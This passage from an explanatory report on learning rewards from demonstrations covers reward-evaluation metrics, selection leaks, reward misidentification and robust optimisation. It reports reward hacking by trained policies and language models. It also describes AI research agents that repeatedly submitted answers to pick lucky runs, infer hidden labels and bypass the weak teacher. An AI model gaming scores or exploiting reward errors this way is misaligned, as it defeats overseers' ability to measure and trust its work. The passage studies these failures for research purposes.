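A final score doesn't show whether the inferred reward matches the true one. Brown and colleagues therefore draw extrapolation plots, in which each point is one recorded run. The horizontal axis shows the run's true return, and the vertical axis shows the return predicted by the inferred reward, rescaled to the same range. Some points are demonstrations, and others are runs not used in training. In the D-REX paper, these extra runs come from agents trained on the true reward for longer than the demonstrator. If the points keep rising beyond the best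 demonstration, the inferred reward assigns higher returns to behaviour that is better than anything in its training data.

For T-REX, the plots showed accurate extrapolation in five of the eight Atari games, and the policy beat the best demonstration in all five. Extrapolation was less accurate in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Pong, the inferred reward was higher for long games that ended without a clear win or loss. Q\*bert was the exception, because the policy scored very high even though the plot showed poor extrapolation.

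A good plot isn't a guarantee either, because it covers only the runs someone chose to include. The better runs in these plots came from agents trained on R*, so they improved in the ways R* rewards. Training on the inferred reward pushes a policy toward whatever behavior scores highest under that reward, which may be unlike any plotted run.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show this. The task is to steer a point around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. On an expert's runs, the correlation between returns under Mirage and under the true reward is almost exactly 1. On a mixture of expert and random movement, their figures imply a correlation of about 0.94, which would still look good on a plot. But an agent trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, compared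 with −5.2 for an agent trained on the true reward.

Two rewards learned by adversarial methods failed in a less artificial way. The policies trained alongside these rewards earned −5.43 and −5.05, about as much as the agent with the true reward. When the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards apparently worked in the situations the original policies visited, but not in those the new policies explored.

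### Measuring the distance between rewards

The rollout method can also make a good reward look bad, because reinforcement learning may fail to optimise it and so produce a bad policy. Gleave and colleagues point out that the method can also make a bad reward look good, if the reward identifies the best option but misjudges the others. That error matters only when the best option is unavailable, as when a driver who normally takes the motorway finds it closed.

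Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two rewards without training a policy:

1. Adjust each reward to remove any potential shaping, such as the charges for keeping or losing the queen in the chess example.
2. Choose a collection of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over these transitions.
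4. Convert it to a distance, D = √( (1 − ρ)/2 ).

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal under the inferred reward has a regret of at most

16K × ‖R*‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R*‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K, which is at least 1, grows if the chosen transitions under-represent those that the optimal policies make. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 or −1 at every step, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200. The theorem improves on that only if D is below 0.125, even with the best possible K.

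EPIC was more informative in practice. In the maze experiment, the researchers calculated distances from the true reward with three collections of transitions, then trained policies in the original maze and in one with the wall moved:

| Reward | EPIC, random movement | EPIC, expert runs | EPIC, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
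| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

A small distance predicted a good policy in both mazes with the mixture. With random movement alone, Mirage looked better than the reward learned from labels, because a random agent rarely reaches the spot where Mirage is wrong. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any black-box test of a reward is informative only about the transitions it covers.

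Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward rather than on how much returns can differ between policies. As in the earlier example of adding and subtracting 100 points, large changes to a reward can cancel on average and leave every policy's return the same. EPIC ignores the probability of each outcome, so it treats such changes as a real difference.

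STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) uses the environment's probabilities to remove such differences as well as shaping. It then rescales both rewards and measures the distance d between them. This distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the inferred reward prefers policy π₂ to π₁, the true loss from switching to π₂ satisfies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest possible return − lowest possible return) × d

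where U is a constant. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which says that some pair of policies really does incur a loss proportional to d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a standard version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot-arm task, however, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, so they may be better for comparing rewards than for judging one by itself.

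STARC's guarantee applies to one environment at a time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests transfer directly, by measuring how far behaviour based on an inferred reward falls short of optimal under 1,000 new sets of environment dynamics. The method did best when it actively chose its training dynamics from the start, and its final result was about three times worse when it cycled through them in a fixed order. All these measurements require R*, so they can test a method on a benchmark but can't certify a reward for a task where R* is unknown.

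### How the hidden reward leaks into the experiment

A learner can benefit from R* without receiving a reward. For example, ranking the demonstrations by their true returns gives T-REX error-free comparisons. When Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking on Hopper, T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The Mechanical Turk workers made more errors than that in most of the Atari games, so results with perfect rankings may overstate how well T-REX works with human rankings.

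Choosing which training run to report can also leak information about the true reward into the results. The T-REX and D-REX papers both report the best of three runs on Atari, as judged by the true score. Suppose a method's scores are normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of three runs will average about 78.5. If the demonstrator scores 40 and the optimum is 100, the reported share of the gap closed would be 64% instead of 50%. A user who didn't know R* couldn't tell which run was best and should expect a score of 70.

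The same problem affects the choice of settings, such as the learning rate and network size. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) reports normalised scores for many combinations of settings. On Ant, 90% of the combinations scored 0.18 or less, but the best scored 1.10. A researcher who tunes on the true reward can report 1.10, while a user without that reward is likely to get a score closer to 0.18.

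Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks. When they used the true reward to choose settings and stopping points, cloning and two other imitation methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. Cloning did significantly better than the expert at turning a pen with a robot hand. The researchers attribute this to selecting by the true reward, since all three methods are meant to copy the expert. When they selected without the true reward, every method did considerably worse on the four robot-hand tasks.

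They also tested substitutes for the true reward. The best was the distance between the states the policy visits and those in the demonstrations. When the researchers used it to choose both the algorithm and its settings, average performance was close to the demonstrator's. That is encouraging for imitation but doesn't help a learner trying to outperform the demonstrator, because a policy with a better strategy may visit different states and so score poorly on this measure. The learner's own inferred reward, the natural alternative, was among the worst substitutes. They suggest this is partly because the reward in adversarial imitation keeps changing during training, which makes scores from different runs hard to compare. A reward that stays fixed, like T-REX's, might do better.

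Researchers can reduce selection effects by fixing the stopping point in advance and reporting every run. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on training language models, picking the best saved model separately for each benchmark raised average scores by 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods, compared with evaluating all methods after the same amount of training. The main conclusions held, but the order of the methods changed in several comparisons where the differences were smaller.

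### Whether the benchmark score is what people wanted

Even a leak-free experiment tests only whether the learner recovered the R* that the researchers chose. For HalfCheetah, Brown and colleagues measured distance travelled, so a robot that crawls faster counts as an improvement, though someone who wanted it to run might disagree. A game's score is a similar convention, as the Q\*bert exploit showed.

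The Mechanical Turk labels offer some indirect evidence. Brown and colleagues gave the workers a short description of each game's goal and counted a label as wrong when it disagreed with the score. Many disagreements were probably careless, and they warn that some workers may have clicked at random. But a label would also have counted as wrong if the worker preferred a cautious game with fewer points, so the experiment can't separate mistakes about R* from a preference for something else.

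### Strong students with weak teachers

Weak-to-strong experiments apply the hidden-reward test to language models. A small model labels examples, and a more capable model trains on those labels, errors included. The researchers have the correct labels but use them only for scoring and training a reference model. Burns and colleagues introduced this setup in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. According to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), their main finding is that the strong student can often outperform its weak teacher.

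The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = [ student trained on weak labels − weak teacher ] ÷ [ student trained on correct labels − weak teacher ]

With scores of 70, 40 and 100, PGR is 0.5, the same share of the gap as in the earlier example. But here the student may have already learned the task in earlier training, and the weak labels may only need to indicate which task to do. A high PGR is therefore weak evidence that a learner without such training could outperform its demonstrators.

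The student can also inherit its teacher's systematic errors. The 2025 paper studied data with misleading patterns, such as bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. It found that weak-to-strong generalisation can fail on such data, and it proposed a remedy and tested it on ten teacher-student pairs.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find better training methods. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics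 and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse.

When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the larger model's knowledge effectively, and they tested only one method.

The agents also found leaks that nobody had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky training runs or work out hidden labels. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and bypassed the weak teacher. That would raise PGR without learning from the teacher, just as a constant reward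 can beat a demonstrator at Atari. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

### What can be tested when nobody can write down R*

Researchers can sometimes build a substitute for R* from a large set of human judgements and use it to test rewards learned from less data. Because EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, researchers can use them to bound the error this substitution introduces. If the substitute is at most 0.05 from R*, which is hard to establish, an inferred reward that is 0.10 from the substitute is at most 0.15 from R*.

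Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping rewards that different methods or datasets produce. They argue that a large group is more likely to be right because several methods have reached a similar answer. This is a form of majority vote, so it fails if the methods share a mistake. Rewards learned from the same demonstrations could easily all miss the same Mirage-like error.

To audit individual learned rewards, Brown and colleagues searched recorded games for the screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, then covered small patches of each screen to see which ones changed the prediction. In Space Invaders, the highest-rated screen showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. In Hero, the lowest-rated screen showed a bomb killing the player's character, and the prediction depended on the character, the explosion and an undamaged wall. Both results look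 sensible, but the policy trained on the Hero reward scored zero. This kind of audit can expose an absurd reward, but it can't show that a plausible one is safe to optimise.

The most direct test is to show people the learner's and the demonstrator's behaviour side by side, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer. If they choose the learner in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is about 50% to 70%, so this result barely establishes an improvement. Hussenot and colleagues warn that human ratings can be expensive and that biased ratings can select biased policies. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better or worse each run is. A robot that wipes a board slightly faster nine times out of ten and breaks it the tenth time could win 90% of comparisons, so evaluators need to examine the worst runs separately.

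## What goes wrong when an inferred reward is optimised

The Mirage reward looked accurate on recorded behaviour but failed once a policy was trained on it. Rewards learned from demonstrations can fail in the same way. The learner fits the reward to the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy into situations they don't cover, where the reward's errors tend to be larger. Training also favours behaviour whose reward is overestimated, because behaviour whose reward is underestimated is less likely to be reinforced.

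Suppose a learner compares 100 equally good options, and its estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the learner picks the option with the highest estimate, which is on average about 2.5 too high. With 10,000 options the average overestimate grows to about 3.9, so a more thorough search makes the winning estimate less trustworthy.

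If the options really differ, picking the best-looking one still helps, but by less than it seems to. Suppose the true values also have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 100 options then appears to be 3.5 above the average option but is really 1.8 above it. If the errors are three times as large, it appears to be 7.9 above average but is really only 0.8 above. With the smaller errors, a learner choosing this way would beat a demonstrator whose behaviour is 1 above average, but with the larger errors it would lose. These figures are only illustrative because they treat the errors as independent, and a neural network's errors aren't, since it gives similar behaviour similar scores.

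*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward predicts people's preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. It constructs an example in which the reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the share of acceptable outputs.

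### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this failure on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers trained an expert on the true reward, added different amounts of noise to its actions, as D-REX does, and labelled which recording in each pair was better. They then trained a neural network to predict reward from 52,326 labelled pairs, using the same pairwise loss as T-REX, and optimised the learned reward with reinforcement learning.

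| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The learned rewards ranked new recordings almost perfectly, yet the policies trained on them did badly. On every task, the failing policy scored higher under the learned reward than the successful one did, so poor optimisation can't explain the failure. Tien and colleagues call this combination of low test error and poor results after optimisation "reward misidentification".

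In the Feeding task, the reward should depend on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the network learned to use the signed difference in their positions, which is positive in front of the face and negative behind it. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, where reducing the signed difference also reduces the distance. Moving the spoon from 10 cm in front of the mouth to 2 cm in front improves both. Moving it on to 5 cm behind the mouth increases the distance but lowers the signed difference to −5, so the learned reward keeps rising. The robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

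In Reacher the problem was a distractor, a feature that has no effect on the true reward but happens to vary with it. Fast-moving states were slightly more common in the good recordings, so the network gave a small bonus for joint speed. The optimised arm folded up and spun faster than in any recording, and so collected far more of this bonus than a normal reaching movement could. Removing the distractors from the network's input improved performance greatly, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because there the network was misusing a relevant feature, the position of the spoon.

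Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of flawed labelling. The simulated person chose randomly in close cases, gave too little weight to early events, skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policy performance fell sharply, but test accuracy stayed high, and for two of the four kinds it was at least as good as with perfect labels. Measured by EPIC distance, the rewards learned from flawed labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels on the training recordings, but further from it on the states that the optimised policies visited. Someone choosing between the rewards by testing them on held-out demonstrations would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

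A reward model also fails if its inputs leave out something people care about. In a separate experiment on Feeding, policies trained on a learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had information about the food, and 4% when it didn't. In the second case, the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy without information about the food still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, which took the food into account.

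In the Itch Scratching task, a scratch counts only if the robot touches the right spot, moves far enough from its last point of contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all this information, but more data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a policy that scratched. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added a feature that directly indicated a successful scratch. Adding this feature means that the designer, rather than the learner, does much of the work of defining the reward.

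These experiments used simulated labels, and the main ones included no comparisons of the new policy's behaviour after training began. Asking people about the spinning arm would probably have exposed the mistake. People can also give more information with each answer. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a stated reason to each comparison to show which difference between two recordings mattered, and reports much less confusion from distractors than with existing methods.

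### Choosing comparisons that expose the confusion

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) looked for a remedy that works with a fixed collection of recordings. In three of their six small grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes still when the agent stops. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, the water becomes still only at the goal, so a learner may infer a reward for still water instead of for reaching the goal. Optimising that reward teaches the agent to stop anywhere.

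The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of recordings. It estimates which unranked recording would reveal most about the reward, and a person then compares that recording with a few on the list until its place is clear. Its place shows how it compares with every other recording on the list. Sorting 20 recordings this way takes at most 69 comparisons and gives the results for all 190 pairs.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 on a task with lava to avoid, and from 12.9 to 18.1 on the simplest navigation task, mainly because it learned the wrong goal in fewer of the five training runs. It made little difference on two tasks where the position of a door or the colour of a key was misleading. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong and warn that wrong answers could mislead the method. However the questions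 are chosen, the method also needs at least one recording that separates the two explanations, such as one of an agent standing still in the wrong place.

### Rules that every demonstrator follows

The recordings are least likely to separate two explanations when everybody avoids the same harm. Suppose the hidden reward for a drive is

R* = −(minutes) − w × (metres driven on the pavement)

and that three recorded drives take 20, 25 and 30 minutes, all without touching the pavement. The second term is zero in every recording, so the difference between the first two drives is 5 points whether w is 0 or 1,000. A perfect ranking of the drives therefore carries no information about w. A learner that prefers small weights will set it to zero, and its policy will take a 12-minute route along 200 metres of pavement if it finds one.

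More demonstrators won't fix this if they all stay off the pavement. The problem may be worse for more serious harms, because people take more care to avoid them, so the recordings are less likely to include any. Adding noise, as D-REX does, can help in this example because random steering would put the car on the pavement in the lowest-ranked recordings. But random actions rarely produce harms that take skill, such as forging a document, so noise provides little evidence about those.

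Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses Pac-Man to illustrate how quickly an agent can abandon a rule that every demonstrator followed. Suppose an agent learns by imitating people who were all nice to the ghosts, then improves through reinforcement learning with the game's score as its reward. It would soon stop being nice, because eating ghosts earns points. Byrnes's agent receives the score directly, but an inferred reward could have the same effect. If every recorded player spared the ghosts, a ranking of their games would show that points are good but not how bad it is to eat a ghost.

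Whether the new behaviour is a failure depends on why the players spared the ghosts. If the players cared about the ghosts, the agent has broken an unstated rule, but if they hadn't realised that Pac-Man can eat ghosts, it has found an improvement. The recordings would look the same in both cases.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such rules from what experts avoid doing. Liu, Xu and colleagues define it in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) as inferring the implicit constraints that experts obey. One early method, described in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), assumes that any route with a higher reward than the demonstration must break some rule, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. For example, if drivers want to save time but nobody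 takes the fastest route, something about that route is probably forbidden.

This reasoning needs a known reward, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states, but here the learner doesn't know the reward. It also conflicts with the aim of outperforming the expert because, applied strictly, it forbids every improvement on the demonstrations, including shortcuts the drivers didn't know about. The early method reduces this problem by adding as few constraints as it can to explain the demonstrations, so it can tolerate some imperfect ones. It still has to attribute each missed opportunity to either a rule or a mistake. This is the same choice between goals and errors that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be made from behaviour.

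### Language models and rewards learned from written answers

For a language model, the demonstrations are written answers, and behavioural cloning is called supervised fine-tuning. To go further, a learner can train a discriminator, as GAIL does, to distinguish the demonstrators' answers from the model's own, and use its output as a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) warn in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* that such a discriminator may learn who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. If the demonstrator has a favourite verb or layout, the model can earn reward by copying it.

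They solve this by leaving the demonstrators' text out of the comparison. They fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. The two models are nearly the same, so the remaining differences between their answers are more likely to reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations. On a test of helpfulness, they used the resulting reward to pick the best of several answers by the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 judged the selected answer better than the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer 93% of the time and worse 3% of the time. On a test of harmlessness, the figures were 68% and 18%. However, picking from a model's existing answers optimises the reward only mildly, and they didn't train a policy on it.

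In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a model on an inferred reward and documented in detail how it exploited that reward. The reward is a discriminator that uses only eight features of an answer, including ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, its mix of topics and its length. The demonstrations were answers GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and for children. They fine-tuned a smaller model on these answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the discriminator's score.

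When the researchers kept the discriminator fixed, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words), although the demonstrations averaged 532. For adult users, the part of the score that depended on length alone was

2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ², where ℓ = tokens ÷ 2,048

By this formula, the extra length multiplied by about ten the odds that the discriminator would classify an answer as the expert's, ignoring how length interacts with the other features. By the end, a randomly chosen expert answer outscored a randomly chosen model answer only about 8% of the time. However, another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 58% of decided comparisons. Fine-tuning alone had reached 79%, so optimising the inferred reward undid much of the gain from imitation.

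Wiliński and colleagues then kept retraining the discriminator on the model's latest answers. Answers stayed near 648 tokens, and the win rate rose to 86%. When they removed length from the features, the win rate was 84% with the fixed discriminator and 85% with the retrained one. The failure therefore came from length, which the researchers could identify because the reward had only eight features. Neither test compares the model with GPT-5.1, so the results show that it improved on cloning, but not that it outperformed the demonstrator.

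Retraining the reward doesn't always stop a policy from exploiting it. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a policy together with a critic whose task was to pick the expert's answer from a pair. The policy learned to cycle through a set of tricks, returning to an old one once the critic no longer detected it. Keeping all past answers and using them in half of the critic's training examples prevented this. Without them, accuracy on mathematics problems was 35.4% instead of 41.3%. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also keeps past answers, gives the discriminator extra training steps, and caps the reward for each token.

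Rewards learned from people's preferences between answers fail in similar ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports Gao and colleagues' finding that the gap between the learned and true reward grows predictably as optimisation continues. It adds that methods without a separate reward model deteriorate similarly.

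If the cause is a change in the kind of answers the reward model has to judge, retraining on more relevant examples should help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new labels. It weights each labelled answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the original one, so an answer that has become three times as likely counts three times as much. This improved results on summarisation and chat, but reweighting can't supply information about kinds of answers the original policy never wrote.

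### Telling an improvement from an exploit

A learner can only outperform its demonstrators by doing something they didn't do, so unfamiliar behaviour alone isn't evidence of failure. For example, in one of Cai and colleagues' tasks, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and the demonstrations were GPT-5's answers. The trained model learned to try a combination, check the result and go back if it was wrong, which the cloned model didn't do. An arithmetic checker that supplied no reward during this training confirmed the benefit. The trained model solved 54.4% of the problems, compared with 40.7% for the cloned model and 57.7% for a model trained on the checker's verdicts. However, the researchers used validation performance to choose which saved version of each model to test. The trained model also didn't outperform GPT-5, since the researchers had discarded every problem that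 GPT-5 failed to solve.

A higher success rate can hide an exploit, however. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from *Robometer* and another general reward model. They counted how often the robot succeeded and how often it failed by opening the upper drawer instead. Before training, these rates were 17.2% and 14.1%. Training changed them as follows, in percentage points:

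| Reward during training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| *Robometer* | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| *Robometer* with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Judged by success rate alone, *Robometer* appeared to be working. The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm, where policies trained with *Robometer* opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training and 10% after training on task completion.

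The explanation uses a standard formula for training with a penalty on departures from the initial policy. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy changes the probability of each run to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score ÷ λ)

With a strong penalty, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. Successful runs averaged 0.64 on *Robometer*'s scale, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs 0.32. If every run had the average score of its type and λ were 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Optimisation can therefore make wrong-drawer failures more common even if the reward ranks them below successes, as long as it ranks them above the many runs in which the robot achieves very little.

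This also suggests a test that researchers can run before training. They let the initial policy act, label its successes and wrong-object failures, and check whether those failures score higher than the runs they could replace. Luo and colleagues used the test in nine studies, making the prediction before training in seven, and it was right in all nine. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the test correctly predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong block, and the share of runs in which it did so rose from 20% to 69%.

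Their repair changes only the suspected cause. After each run, they returned every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position, re-rendered the images and scored the new ones. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward, while opening the right one earned as much as before. If a policy's advantage disappears after an edit like this, the advantage came from something outside the task. But both the test and the repair work only if someone has identified the unwanted outcome in advance.

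A more general check is to score the policy with a second reward not used in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two scores as a measure of over-optimisation. If the training reward keeps rising while the second one falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the training reward. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the policy is not doing this, because both rewards may contain the same error.

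The Pac-Man agent could pass all these checks. Its game score would be higher, a second reward learned from the same players would be just as uninformative about ghosts, and a list of known failures might not mention ghosts. To find out whether the agent had improved, researchers would need to show its games to the players and ask whether they had spared the ghosts on purpose.

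## Ways to limit how far a policy departs from the demonstrations

Asking the players why they spared the ghosts can expose a mistake only after training. Other methods try to limit the damage in advance, in case the inferred reward is wrong and nobody notices. Some look for a policy that does acceptably under many plausible rewards, while others keep the policy close to what the demonstrators or a clone of them would have done. All these methods give up some possible improvement.

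### How far a policy could fall short

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the worst that could plausibly happen if a given policy were put to use. They assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Together with the demonstrations, these assumptions give each possible reward a probability, and the full set of probabilities is called the posterior. Their method has four steps:

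1. Draw N rewards at random from the posterior.
2. For each one, calculate how far the policy falls short of the best possible return.
3. Sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest.
4. Report the shortfall at position k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

Here α is the share of the posterior that the bound should cover, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, k is 1,916. We can then be 95% confident that the policy's shortfall is at most the 1,916th value under at least 95% of the posterior. k is 16 higher than 1,900, which is 95% of 2,000, to allow for sampling error.

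Brown and Niekum tested the bound on policies that Abbeel and Ng's method had learned on 200 random maps. From a single demonstration, the average bound was 0.94. A bound derived from Syed and Schapire's work was 143, which is useless because returns in this task lie between −10 and 10. Lowering it to 0.94 would take 23,146 demonstrations. The older bound is looser because it has to hold for every reward, however unlikely. The new one covers only the likely rewards, so it can be wrong, but the true shortfall stayed within it about 98% of the time.

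A driving test showed that resemblance to the demonstrator can be a poor guide to safety. The single demonstration avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. A policy that also avoided collisions but preferred the right lane got a bound of 0.85, one that ignored other cars got 1.09, and one that tried to hit them got 2.44. A worst-case comparison of feature expectations ranked the safe policy last of the three, because cars spend far more time in lanes than in collisions and its lane preference therefore counted as the largest departure from the demonstration.

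The bound depends on how noisy the learner assumes the demonstrator is. It was often too low when the learner assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator (β = 50) but the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. In his slides *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, Niekum calls the method data-efficient but computationally intractable, because sampling rewards requires solving the task repeatedly. He presents Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior from ranked demonstrations without training policies during inference, as a more practical successor. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the bound to decide which demonstration to request next.

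### Weighing the average against the bad cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the posterior to choose a policy rather than to judge a finished one. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × E[X] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[X]

where X is the policy's return under a reward drawn from the posterior. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average of X over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. At λ = 1 the learner cares only about the average, and at λ = 0 only about the bad cases.

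X can also be the policy's advantage over the demonstrator. Suppose that a policy beats the demonstrator by 10 points under 99% of the posterior and loses by 20 under the other 1%. With α = 0.95, the worst 5% consists of that 1% and another 4% in which the policy wins, so

CVaR = [ 1 × (−20) + 4 × 10 ] / 5 = 4

A maximin learner would reject this policy because it can lose. BROIL chooses it over copying the demonstrator at every λ, since copying scores zero on both terms. If the rare loss were 500 points, the CVaR would be −92 and the average 4.9, and BROIL would choose the policy over copying only for λ above about 0.95. Value at risk, the cut-off for the worst 5%, is +10 in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish a small loss from a large one.

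Because copying the demonstrations scores zero, a policy that maximises this version of the objective can't have a negative average advantage. This guarantee holds only under the learner's own posterior.

Using advantage instead of return can change which behaviour counts as cautious. In one experiment, a demonstrator crossed white cells and avoided red ones, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. At λ = 0, the version of BROIL based on advantage avoided red cells completely, and it took shortcuts through them only as λ rose. The version based on return took a shortcut through one red cell even at λ = 0, because white cells might also carry a high penalty, which made a long detour risky. Brown and colleagues scored every method on the posterior that BROIL had optimised, without choosing a true reward, so BROIL's lead over the other methods is partly a result of how they were scored.

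The original method requires a model of how the environment works and suits tasks with up to thousands of states. Javed and colleagues adapted it to continuous control as PG-BROIL, which learns by trial and error. During training, it gives each sampled reward a weight of λ, plus (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if the current policy does badly under that reward. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a reward under which the policy does badly counts six times as much as the others.

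They tested PG-BROIL on two tasks in which people's preferences between a few pairs of demonstrations left the reward unclear. TrashBot has to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border area. In Reacher, an arm has to reach a target, and no demonstration enters a certain region that may be good or bad:

| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey area | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in unknown region |
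|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Average reward (Bayesian REX) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

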